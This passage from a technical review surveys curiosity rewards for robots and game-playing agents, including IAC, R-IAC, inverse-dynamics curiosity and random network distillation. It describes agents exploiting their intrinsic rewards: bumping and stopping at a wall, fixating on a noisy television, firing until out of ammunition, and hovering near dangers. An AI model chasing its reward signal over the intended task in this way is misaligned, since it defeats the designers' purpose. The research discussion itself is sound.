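Measurements like these show how much outcomes vary but not which term the variation belongs to. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in pushing objects. A 2016 dataset by Yu and colleagues contains a very large number of pushes by an industrial robot. According to *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016), Yu's team varied the surface, the object's shape, and the position, direction, speed and acceleration of the push. The robot also repeated the same push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces.

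*Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) examined these repeated pushes. Each time, a thin rod pushed a block 150 millimetres at 20 millimetres per second. The robot then hooked the rod into a ring on the block and dragged the block back to the middle. The push was always identical relative to the block's starting position, but the block's path varied a lot. On some surfaces the paths formed several separate bundles. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) had treated this kind of variation as random friction.

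Ma and Rodriguez found a simpler explanation. Dragging the block back did not return it to exactly the same orientation, and the surfaces resisted sliding more in some directions than in others, just as friction on wood differs along and across the grain. The block would therefore seem unpredictable to anyone who ignored its starting orientation. When they plotted the same paths relative to the table, paths that began at different orientations hardly ever crossed.

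They then fitted a curve that predicts the result of each push from the block's starting orientation. The first column of numbers below gives the spread of the block's movement along one axis when the orientation is ignored, and the second gives the typical error when the orientation is known. The last column is calculated from the squares of these two numbers.

| Surface | Orientation ignored (mm) | Orientation known (mm) | Squared error removed |
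|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 11.39 | 1.56 | 98% |
| Plywood | 8.57 | 3.39 | 84% |
| Delrin (a hard plastic) | 3.21 | 1.61 | 75% |
| ABS (another plastic) | 5.31 | 3.21 | 63% |

Here $h$ is the starting orientation, and the last column estimates how much of the variance came from it. Ma and Rodriguez seem to have tested the curve on the same pushes they fitted it to, but with 2,000 pushes per surface, overfitting can hardly explain reductions this large. On delrin, however, knowing the orientation did not improve the prediction of how far the block would turn, which had varied little to begin with.

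They attribute part of the remaining variation to wear. On ABS and delrin, the cycle of pushing and dragging kept returning the block to nearly the same orientation, so it rubbed the same tracks hundreds of times and the friction gradually changed. A robot that repeatedly runs into the same wall would presumably dent both the wall and itself, so its world model would have to keep relearning a bounce it might otherwise have learned to predict.

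In this case the hidden variable was easy to measure once someone thought of it, but others are much harder. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a phone that falls flat onto the ground, so that two of its corners land at almost the same moment. If the left corner lands slightly earlier, it can stick, and the phone turns about it until the right corner hits, and then the left one lifts off. If the right corner lands first, the opposite happens. The phone may also come to rest. All three results are physically reasonable, and the difference in landing that decides between them may be too small for a practical sensor to detect.

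A robot with a flat bumper that meets a wall head-on would have the same problem with its two front corners. The robot would turn one way if the left corner touched first and the other way if the right corner did. A world model that minimizes squared error would predict the average of the two turns, which is no turn.

Halm and Posa add that the materials deform over distances and times far too small for robot sensors to resolve. In the 2026 experiments with aluminium and chipboard, the contact lasted 1 to 2 milliseconds, roughly the time between two readings of the motion-capture system. A robot with ordinary sensors would get one reading before the impact and one after it, but none during the contact to explain the difference.

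Sometimes the hidden variable is in the robot's own body. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out that an arm's natural movement after an impact depends on how its joints were bent at that moment, not only on the position and angle of its hand. A world model given only the hand's position and angle is missing one of the causes of that movement, even though the robot may have sensors in every joint.

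### When the learner is the problem

Some collisions remain hard to predict even when the robot measures everything relevant, because its learner cannot represent what happens. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues tested this on six common impact formulas in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017). Each formula has two adjustable numbers, for friction and bounciness. A robot dropped a flat object 2,000 times between two lubricated sheets of glass while cameras tracked it 250 times per second, and 1,718 drops gave usable data.

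For every impact, Fazeli and colleagues checked whether a formula could produce the observed result with any values of its two numbers. Depending on the formula, it could do so for only 36 to 46 percent of the drops. None of the formulas can produce backspin, for example, in which the contact point reverses its sliding direction during the impact. If a robot used one of these formulas as its world model, more than half of the impacts would leave an error that practice could not remove. Some of the mismatch may come from the cameras. Fazeli and colleagues say they cannot separate measurement error from the error of the formulas, although they designed the equipment to keep measurement error small.

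The fitted numbers were also hard to interpret. When all the drops were fitted together, the best value for bounciness was about 0.5 in every formula, but the best values for single impacts varied widely. The best value for friction was between 0.06 and 0.12, while a slow sliding test with the same materials gave 0.3. The formulas had only two adjustable numbers, so the fitted values also reflected vibration, small deformations and everything else the formulas left out.

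Collisions are difficult for neural networks too, even though they have far more than two adjustable numbers. Training tends to produce smooth functions, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, but an impact changes an object's velocity almost instantly. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) studied the effect in simulation, where they could vary the stiffness of the ground. In their simplest example, an object falls onto springy ground and a network predicts its later velocity from its initial velocity. When they made the ground 25 times stiffer, the networks' average error became about five times as large.

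Their main experiment used a simulated die with sides of 10 centimetres, which they threw thousands of times on soft, medium and hard ground. They added small measurement errors, as a real camera would, and divided the network's error on new throws into three parts:

- The error that the exact simulator makes when it starts from the slightly wrong measurements. No learner with the same information could be expected to do much better.
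- The additional error that the network makes on the throws it was trained on.
- The further error that it makes on new throws.

The first part of the error corresponds roughly to noise and hidden causes, since measurement errors hide the die's true position and speed. On hard ground, it made up only about half of the network's error on its training data, and the other half came from the learner. A large enough network might be able to represent the right answer, but training did not find it, and for a robot the effect is the same as if the network could not represent it.

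When Parmar and colleagues increased the number of training throws from 50 to 5,000, the third part shrank by a factor of more than 100 on soft and medium ground, but by less than 10 on hard ground. For predictions a third of a second ahead, a network trained with 5,000 throws on hard ground did worse than one trained with 50 on soft ground.

Real collisions may be even harder to predict. The simulated die sank 12 millimetres into the ground even on the hard setting, and real objects are usually much stiffer than that. But a robot that bounces off a wall may hit it only once, whereas a tumbling die hits the ground several times in quick succession before it comes to rest.

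Other learners have done better since. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that graph neural networks can learn rigid contact, although earlier work had suggested that neural networks could not. These networks represent objects as sets of linked points and compute how the points affect one another. According to *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024), simulators built from them can become more accurate than a conventional physics simulator fitted to the same real objects, even when trained on fairly few recorded movements.

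A collision that was too complex for a robot's learner in 2007 may therefore be learnable now, and an error-seeking robot with a better learner would stop seeking it out. But the robot would still get stuck on the wall with two panels. As long as the panels look alike, even a perfect learner's best guess is 0.45 of the impact speed, and the robot gets the same reward for every crash.

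## 2003–2009: rewarding progress in place of error

A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction error, rather than for the error itself, has no lasting reason to hit a wall that it bounces off unpredictably, because the error is as large after a thousand bounces as after ten. Schmidhuber had rewarded a simulated agent for reducing its error in 1991, and in 2003 Kaplan and Oudeyer tried a related reward on a physical robot in *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*. Their formula led to a new trap, in which a robot alternates between bumping into the wall and stopping to look at it.

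### A reward for rising predictability

The robot was a Sony AIBO that could turn its head and find the brightest point in each camera image. It learned to predict where its head and the bright point would be after the next movement. Kaplan and Oudeyer defined predictability as 1 minus the prediction error $e_t$ and rewarded the robot for each increase:

$$r_t = \max(0,\; e_{t-1} - e_t).$$

The robot received no penalty when predictability dropped. To choose a movement, it simulated several possible sequences and picked the one with the largest total expected reward.

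In a simulation with a moving light and progress as the only reward, the robot learned to predict the effects of its movements and kept trying new ones. The physical robot then spent 10 minutes in front of an ordinary office scene, where it moved its head around one bright spot for a while and then went on to another. This trial is weak evidence about the progress reward, because the robot also got rewards of equal weight for rising familiarity and for keeping the bright point steady horizontally and vertically.

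### Bump, stop, look

In 2004, Oudeyer and Kaplan explained that such a reward would lead a robot that can drive around to keep bumping into a wall and stopping. Suppose the prediction error is 0.8 when the robot hits the wall and 0.05 when it stands still in front of it, because a motionless view is easy to predict. Each time the robot stops after a bump, the error falls by 0.75, so it gets a reward of 0.75 for progress although it has learned nothing. The next bump raises the error again without a penalty, so the robot averages 0.375 per action for as long as it alternates between bumping and stopping. An activity that it is really learning, with an error that falls by 0.01 per try, gives it only 0.01 per try.

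*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes the same trap with a television that shows only static. The robot's error rises when it opens its eyes and falls when it closes them again.

The trap depends on the rule that a rise in error costs nothing. If rises counted as negative rewards, the rewards for $n$ actions would add up to

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \dots + (e_{n-1} - e_n) = e_0 - e_n .$$

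Everything in between cancels, so the robot could earn the 0.75 only once, however often it bumped and stopped. But its total reward would then depend only on how small its last error was, which suggests that its best plan would be to stop in front of the wall and stay there. Oudeyer and colleagues described this version in 2007, but they expected it to make a robot switch restlessly between activities.

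Either way, the reward fails because it compares errors from different activities. The evidence for the trap is only this kind of reasoning, since none of these papers reports a run in which a robot fell into it. The 2003 robot had little opportunity to get trapped because it only moved its head.

### Comparing like with like

Oudeyer and Kaplan's remedy was to compare each error with earlier errors in similar situations. This is the learning progress that their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), uses as its reward. In the form that Oudeyer and colleagues described in 2007, it works like this:

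1. After every action, the robot stores an example, which consists of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. The algorithm sorts the examples into regions, each of which should cover one kind of situation. It starts with a single region. When a region reaches 250 examples, the algorithm cuts it in two at some value of one sensor reading or one action setting, such as the speed of the left wheel.
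3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the examples in that region. In the experiments, the predictor looked up the most similar stored example and predicted the same outcome.
4. Each region also has a list of its squared prediction errors. The list grows only when the robot acts in that region, so two neighbouring entries may be hours apart.
5. The algorithm averages about 25 of the latest errors on the list and subtracts the result from the same average 15 entries earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
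6. To choose an action, the algorithm generates a number of candidates and finds the region that each belongs to. It takes the candidate whose region showed the most progress when the robot last acted there.
7. In a fixed share of cases, between 10 and 35 percent depending on the version, the robot acts at random instead.

If $\bar e_n(t)$ is the average of the errors in region $n$ up to its $t$-th entry, the reward is

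$$L_n = \bar e_n(t-15) - \bar e_n(t).$$

With separate predictors, practice at one activity cannot overwrite what the robot has learned about another, and the robot only has to search one small region to make a prediction. Oudeyer and colleagues estimated that an ordinary computer could make each prediction in a few milliseconds even with 3 million examples, or about 34 days of experience for their robot dog.

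The algorithm chooses each cut so that the outcomes within each side are as similar as possible. For example, suppose a region has six examples. In order of increasing wheel speed, the robot moved 0, 0, 0, 8, 2 and 5 centimetres in the second after each action. It stood still in the first three cases and bounced off a wall in the others. For each possible cut, the algorithm adds up the squared distance of every outcome from the average on its side. Without a cut, the total is 55.5. A cut between the third and fourth examples reduces it to 18, and the next best cut reduces it only to 36.75. The algorithm therefore separates standing still from bumping into the wall, without being told that they are different activities.

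This cut removes the trap. The error stays around 0.8 in the bumping region and around 0.05 in the standing region, so neither region shows progress, and the fall from 0.8 to 0.05 no longer appears on any list. The table compares the three rewards for these actions and for practice with a drawer, where the error has reached 0.40 and is falling by 0.01 per try.

| Action | Reward for error | Reward of 2003 | Progress within a region |
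|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the wall after standing still | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still after hitting the wall | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Continuing to practise with the drawer | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The last figure is 0.15 because the algorithm compares averages that lie 15 tries apart. The error stays flat whether the wall has two panels that look alike, is too complicated for the learner or has truly random bounces, so the learner gets no lasting reward.

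Before the first cut, a single region covers everything the robot does. Every candidate action therefore has the same expected progress, and the robot acts at random until it has 250 examples.

### The objection to measuring one step at a time

Schmidhuber's agent had also compared errors in similar situations, but in a small grid world where only identical situations counted as similar. Oudeyer and colleagues doubted that the method would transfer to a robot, because the errors keep changing as the robot learns, and a neural network that estimates them might apply an estimate to situations where it is wrong.

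They also objected to the measure itself, which they describe as the error in a situation before the robot experiences it minus the error in exactly the same situation afterwards. This measure works only if the world model learns slowly. A predictor that looks up stored examples learns each outcome in a single step. When the robot watches Schmidhuber's random lamp, such a predictor is wrong half of the time, but it is always right when tested again on the moment it has just stored. The error drops from an average of 0.5 to 0 with every look, so white noise would produce a large reward forever. Even with a slow learner, a single comparison depends heavily on chance.

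This objection is convincing against a reward that retests the world model after each example, but less so against Schmidhuber's confidence module, which averages over many errors and does not test predictions of the same moment twice.

### The room with the toy

Oudeyer and colleagues tested IAC in the same simulated room as MAX, where the pitch of the robot's sound controlled the toy. Besides the random range of pitches, the room had an easy range and a complex one. In the easy range, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance between them was always close to zero. In the complex range, the toy stood still, and the robot had to learn how its two wheel speeds changed the distance.

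For the first 250 actions, the robot used all pitches equally. The algorithm then made its first split, by pitch, which separated the easy range from the other two. The error in the easy range was falling fastest, so the robot spent most of its time there. Its occasional random actions still added examples from the rest of the pitch range, and after about 320 actions the algorithm separated the random range from the complex one. Once the error in the easy range levelled off near zero, the robot moved on to the complex range, which the algorithm split further by wheel speeds. After the first 250 actions, the robot rarely used the random range.

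At first, a robot that acted at random made better predictions in the complex range than the progress-seeking robot, because the progress-seeking robot was still busy with the easy range. In a typical run, the progress-seeking robot took the lead after about 3,000 actions, when it began to spend 85 percent of its time in the complex range.

Over 100 runs, the progress-seeking robot's error levelled off after an average of 4,583 actions. The random robot took 11,980, about 2.6 times as many. By then the random robot had tried the complex range about 4,000 times. The progress-seeking robot had tried it fewer than 2,000 times, by a rough count, so it must also have chosen more useful actions within that range. The progress-seeking robot ended up only slightly more accurate, with an error of about 0.09 compared with 0.096.

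MAX, the error-seeking robot in this experiment, used the same regions and predictors as the progress-seeking robot. It differed only in choosing actions from the region with the largest average error, so the comparison is fair. Oudeyer and colleagues concluded that the progress-seeking robot also learned faster than MAX, but the factor of 2.6 comes from the comparison with random choice.

The room suited the algorithm. The three kinds of situation were equally common and differed in a single action setting, pitch, so two straight cuts were enough to separate them. The robot could also switch between them at any moment by changing the pitch. In a kitchen, the boundary between learnable and unlearnable situations might depend on the robot's position, its direction and the time of day all at once, and in that case no single cut would separate them.

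### The robot dog on the play mat

In the Playground Experiment, the same algorithm ran on an AIBO that sat on a baby play mat with toys around it. For each action, the robot chose up to five numbers. Two set the direction of its head, two set the strength and angle of a bash with its leg, and one set how deeply it crouched to bite. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to discover that one toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. Random actions seldom had any effect, because the robot had to face the right toy and make the right movement at the same time.

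In a typical run from 2004, Oudeyer and colleagues distinguished five phases:

- The robot acted at random.
- It stopped biting and bashing, and mostly looked around.
- It bit and bashed in all directions, usually with no toy in front of it.
- It turned towards the toys but did not match the movement to the toy.
- It bit the toy for biting and bashed the toy for bashing, at times 30 times as often as it would have done by chance.

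Other runs followed a similar course, although some phases occurred in a different order or not at all. The experimenters decided for themselves where each phase began and ended, and a run on the physical robot could take nearly a day. For the 2007 paper, they therefore recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, fitted a model to the results and ran the experiment 200 times in the model.

In 34 percent of these runs, the robot first looked around, then practised biting and bashing, each without aiming at first and later on the right toy. Every run included a period of frequent successful bites, and 78 percent included a period of frequent successful bashes. In most runs, the robot concentrated on biting before bashing. Looking takes two settings, biting three and bashing four, so the usual order was from simple to complicated. Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded the robot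 for biting anything.

The experiment shows that rewarding progress can lead a robot through several activities in turn, but it is a poor test of resistance to noise. The main uncontrolled events were people walking past and setting off the swing sensor. The fitted model probably smoothed out most of this noise, since such models tend to predict averages. Oudeyer and colleagues also did not run an error-seeking robot on the play mat, so it is unknown whether one would have got stuck.

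The robot's movements were ready-made. An automatic controller ran the leg motors during a bash, so the robot learned where to aim but not how to perform the movement. If it had also had to work out the motor commands, it would have faced far more possible actions, nearly all of them useless. The toys also came to rest before each new action, so the robot did not have to account for its earlier actions.

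IAC also planned only one action ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this to keep the results easy to interpret, and it was enough on the mat because both toys were always within reach. But a robot that has to cross a room to reach a drawer makes no learning progress on the way, so it might never set off. The team expected later versions to need reinforcement learning that can handle delayed rewards.

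### R-IAC and regions cut in the wrong place

Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, identified a problem with how the original algorithm used regions. It always favored the region with the most progress, so when it split a uniformly promising region in two, one half would come out slightly ahead by chance and the robot would neglect the other. Because the algorithm never stopped splitting regions, the robot concentrated on smaller and smaller parts of what it could learn.

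Their new version, Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, makes four changes. It cuts a region where the difference in progress between the two sides is largest, instead of looking at the outcomes. It keeps the old region after a cut and continues to measure progress there, so a bad cut does less harm. In 10 percent of actions, it chooses a region by its progress and then takes the action in that region with the largest expected error. The fourth change is that the robot no longer always goes to the best region. It chooses region $n$ with probability

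$$P_n = \frac{L_n - L_{\min}}{\sum_i (L_i - L_{\min})},$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest progress of any region. If three regions have progress of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, the robot chooses the first 53 percent of the time, the second 47 percent and the third never. The original algorithm would have chosen the first every time.

Under this formula, the robot may choose a region of white noise just because another region has lower progress. Suppose progress is 0.10 in one region, 0 in a region of white noise, and −0.05 in a third region, where error has risen for a while. When the robot chooses by progress, it then picks these regions 75, 25 and 0 percent of the time, respectively.

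Baranes and Oudeyer tested both versions in two simulated settings with large unlearnable parts. In one, a robot arm with a single-pixel camera at its tip stood in a room whose ceiling flickered with white noise. The front wall had a chequered pattern that became finer from left to right, and the other surfaces were plain white. The new version concentrated on the pattern, starting with the coarse part and moving to the finer parts. The old version avoided the ceiling but did not concentrate on the pattern, and it spent time on a plain wall with almost nothing to learn. Over 30 runs, the old version predicted the learnable parts better than random choice did, and the new version beat the old one by a larger margin.

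In the other, harder setting, a robot had two arms, with a camera on the tip of one, and had to learn when and where the camera would see its other hand. The camera could also see randomly moving clouds through a window, but in most arm positions it saw neither the hand nor the clouds. After 100,000 actions, the old algorithm predicted the hand's position only slightly better than choosing actions at random did. The new one was much better, and it spent about three times as long with the hand in or near the camera's view. Its world model also let the robot move its hand more accurately to a chosen point in the camera image.

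IAC had a clear advantage, the earlier factor of 2.6, when a third of all actions were worth practising and a setting on the robot separated them from the rest. It lost most of that advantage when useful actions were rare and depended on four joint angles together. A progress-seeking robot's performance therefore depends heavily on how it groups situations. The 2009 experiments compared two ways of measuring progress, but they did not include an error-seeking robot for comparison. They also took place entirely in simulation, and Baranes and Oudeyer left tests of learning efficiency on complex physical robots for later.

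### The cost of measuring progress

Noise can look like progress when the algorithm averages over only a few errors. For the random lamp, a predictor that looks up stored examples makes squared errors of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true progress is zero, but two averages of 25 errors, taken 15 entries apart, typically differ by about 0.11 in either direction. A learnable activity whose error falls by 0.001 per try shows real progress of only 0.015 over the same interval. When the lamp's average error happens to fall, the lamp therefore looks several times more worthwhile than the learnable activity.

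Unlike an error-seeking robot, a progress-seeking one doesn't stay with the lamp forever. Each further look adds a new error to the list, and after 40 looks the errors that produced the false progress have all dropped out of the calculation. But other false progress may have appeared by then. The algorithm also keeps dividing the noise into more regions, and the original version goes to whichever region looks best. Among ten regions of pure noise like the lamp, the best one typically shows false progress of about 0.17. If bad luck makes a learnable activity seem to be getting worse, the robot stays away from it, and only random actions can correct the mistake.

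Averaging over more errors makes real progress easier to distinguish from noise. Oudeyer and Kaplan's first version compared two successive averages of 150 errors each. At that length, the lamp's false progress shrinks to about 0.06, while the slow activity shows 0.15. However, the algorithm then needs 300 errors from a region before it has a full measurement, and it takes longer to detect that an activity has stopped improving.

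Even the shorter averages require 40 errors per region. A new region starts with its parent's list of errors, but the average from that list describes the mixture of situations before the split. In a kitchen with 1,000 kinds of situation, a robot would need 40,000 actions to measure each kind once. At one action per second, that would take about 11 hours, and by then many of the measurements would be out of date.

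For the robot at the wall, each of those 40 errors is a crash. The reward does not depend on how hard the robot hits the wall, so the robot has to crash repeatedly to find out that there is nothing to learn. It also keeps crashing afterwards, because some of its actions remain random (30 percent in R-IAC). If one in twenty of the available actions drives the robot into the wall, then at one action per second, random actions alone cause about 54 crashes an hour.

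## 2017–2019: curious agents in games and the noisy television

Learning progress became harder to measure once researchers trained simulated agents directly on images. IAC sorted situations by splitting its data at one value of one sensor. The agents in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* received four grey images of 42 by 42 pixels at a time, or 7,056 readings, and the brightness of a single pixel seldom separates one kind of situation from another. Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. This was fair for agents that learned from images but too broad as a general claim, because IAC had measured learning progress on a robot with a few sensors.

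Such agents still needed a reason to explore. DQN, an early program that learned Atari video games with a deep neural network, scored 0 percent of the human average in Montezuma's Revenge, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. In that game, a player may have to take hundreds of steps past deadly obstacles between one reward and the next. Prediction error could provide rewards in between with little computation. Any network that predicts the next image produces an error at every step, without regions or lists of past errors, and researchers could run it on many copies of a game at once.

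### Features that reveal the agent's own action

Predicting every pixel would have brought back the noise problem. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so if it were rewarded for errors in its pixel predictions, it would keep watching the leaves. They divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it, like the leaves. They wanted the world model to predict only the first two.

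Instead of listing what belongs in each group, they trained the agent to work it out:

1. An encoder network turns each observation $s$ into a shorter list of 288 numbers, its features $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training it to guess better also adjusts the encoder.
3. The world model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
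4. The reward is the squared error of this prediction, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

The agent still seeks errors, but only errors in predicting the features. Suppose it stands at a window and turns left or right. The window frame shifts across the image, showing which way the agent turned. Training does not push the encoder to represent the leaves, because they give no information about the turn, and anything the features leave out cannot cause an error.

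If the agent has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel, the only sign that it pressed the button is a new picture. The encoder therefore has to represent something about that picture to distinguish pressing the button from standing still. The world model then has to predict features of a picture that nobody could know in advance. Because the agent sees several frames at once, the encoder could in principle represent only that the picture has just changed, which is predictable, but nothing in the training makes it leave out what the new picture shows.

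A robot that drives into a wall has the same problem. The distance it rolls back indicates how hard it drove, so the features would probably include the bounce. Burda and colleagues also warn that the features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect, which could include the other driver's vehicle.

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in the video game Doom, on a map of nine rooms where the only task reward was for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to find it, while the agent with inverse-dynamics features reached a perfect score. It still did so after they replaced 40 percent of the image with white noise, which badly hurt an agent that predicted pixels. However, the noise filled the same part of the image in every room, whatever the agent did, so although it could obscure the differences between rewards,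 it could not draw the agent to any particular place. The experiment therefore shows that the features filter out noise that is always present, which is easier than resisting noise that the agent can seek out.

Without any task reward, the agent learned to walk along corridors and visit many rooms, while an agent that acted at random often got stuck against a wall. In this game a wall only stops the player, so a collision is easy to predict, and an agent rewarded for prediction errors gains little by repeating it.

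### Fifty-four environments without a task

Burda and colleagues then tested this kind of curiosity on a much larger scale, in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both paddles, two physics simulations and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers compared inverse-dynamics features with three alternatives: raw pixels, features from a network that learns to compress images, and random features, which come from a network whose settings stay at their random starting values.

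Agents that predicted pixels did badly in every environment. Agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70 percent. Burda and colleagues attribute the good results with random features partly to the features' stability. Learned features keep changing during training, so the world model's prediction targets change too.

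Some of the agents played surprisingly well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. In Pong, an agent controlling both paddles produced rallies so long that they broke the program running the game. An agent trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In the physics simulations, an ant-like robot with eight joints began to walk, and an agent with a paddle learned to hit two balls.

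These results are the best evidence in favour of rewarding prediction error. One simple reward, which used no information about any game's rules, led to useful behaviour in dozens of games, and Burda and colleagues did not observe the noise problem in any of them. They suggest that game designers arrange new challenges to lead players onwards, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to move towards success. They compare the designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners. If the comparison holds, the same might be true of many places where robots will work, because people design homes and factories too. An engineer who expects this could reasonably choose prediction error over a measure of progress that takes more computation.

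But beating random play is a weak test, and even the better kind of agent failed it in a quarter of the Atari games. In some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Scores also measure how well seeking surprise fits a game's goal, rather than how much the agent has learned about the game. In Bowling, the agent outplayed agents trained on the score, and OpenAI thinks this was because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so attraction to an unpredictable signal happened to reward good play. In Bank Heist, that attraction did not reward good play. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that an agent with inverse-dynamics features kept leaving and re-entering a maze, which moved the banks to random places each time.

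### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen the noise problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the furthest room. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained only on the task reward never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time.

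The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features, but in some long runs the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward probably helped, because an agent that reaches the goal by chance gets a reward that doesn't fade with practice. A robot with no task would have no comparable reward to draw it away from the screen.

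Like Schmidhuber's random lamp, the television stays attractive however often the agent has seen each channel. Suppose it has $K$ equally likely channels, and the features of any two differ by a squared distance of 1. The best prediction is the average of all the channels, with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{K-1}{2K}.$$

With 3 channels this is 0.33, and with 30 it is 0.48. A few channels are almost as good a trap as many.

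Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, a world model that is too simple or an incomplete view of the surroundings can cause the same problem without any randomness. Oudeyer and colleagues had made a similar point in 2007.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, came across a case of this by accident. They trained agents in randomly generated mazes with the standard set of actions, which included firing a laser-like gadget. The agent with inverse-dynamics features kept firing until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the marks it made on the walls should be predictable in theory, but that predicting them apparently required a deeper knowledge of physics than the agent had.

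When Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward, this agent scored 72 on a measure of how much of the maze it had covered, while an agent with no reward at all scored 191. When they also removed the firing action, the scores were 87 and 217. Without it, videos showed that the curious agent tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that small movements changed its view most there, which made the next image hardest to predict. If so, the agent stayed near walls because of what it saw there, not because it bounced off them.

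### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, the noise problem also appeared in an ordinary game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained an error-seeking agent on Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the new one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, and the two possible views were very different.

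Their remedy was to give the agent something else to predict. A fixed network with random settings turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, sees the same image and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the predictor's squared error,

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat f$ the predictor. For an unfamiliar image the error is usually large, and it shrinks as the agent sees more images like it. In a check with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor mostly on zeros and found that its error on another digit fell as they added more examples of that digit.

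Suppose the fixed network turns a picture of Schmidhuber's random lamp into 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.3 when it is off. A world model has to predict the next picture, so it keeps making errors. The predictor receives the picture first and only has to learn which number goes with it. After enough examples, its error is close to zero, even though the lamp is still random. The predictor's target is never random, and giving both networks the same structure ensures that the predictor can represent it.

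This would also help at the wall with two panels, because a robot that has seen both kinds of bounce a few times finds both familiar. But the reward no longer measures what the robot has learned about its actions. The robot would get no reward for a drawer it has often seen open and shut, even if its world model still could not predict what pulling the handle does.

Burda and colleagues compared the method with an agent that had no curiosity and with one that sought the prediction error of a world model. The error-seeking agent differed from the original method only in what its network had to predict. All three agents received the game's own rewards. The table shows their average final scores.

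| Game | No curiosity | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that sought prediction error did much worse than the agent without curiosity. In Venture, it did nearly as well as the new method, while the agent without curiosity scored nothing. So whether seeking error helped or hurt depended on the game, even with the same sticky actions.

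The high score that random network distillation reached in Montezuma's Revenge also depended on other techniques and long training, with most of the experiments using nearly 2 billion frames of play. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an older reward, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar images, matched the newer ones and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. That comparison tested random network distillation without those other techniques, which might also have helped the older reward.

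As a side effect of the new reward, the agent often stayed near dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so they stay unfamiliar and keep bringing a reward.

OpenAI described random network distillation as "immune" to the noisy television. This is plausible for a television with a few channels, since every picture soon becomes familiar. Sticky actions are similar because they lead back to the same two rooms. With white noise, however, every frame is new to the agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found that both random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features failed when agents could trigger noise made up of many different images.

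### Rewarding distance from what the agent remembers

Savinov and colleagues took another approach to the remote control. If a new picture is only one action away from the last one, it took no effort to reach and should not count as new. Their agent rewards itself for observations that are many steps away from those it remembers:

1. A comparison network learns from recorded play to judge whether two images lie within about five actions of each other or much further apart.
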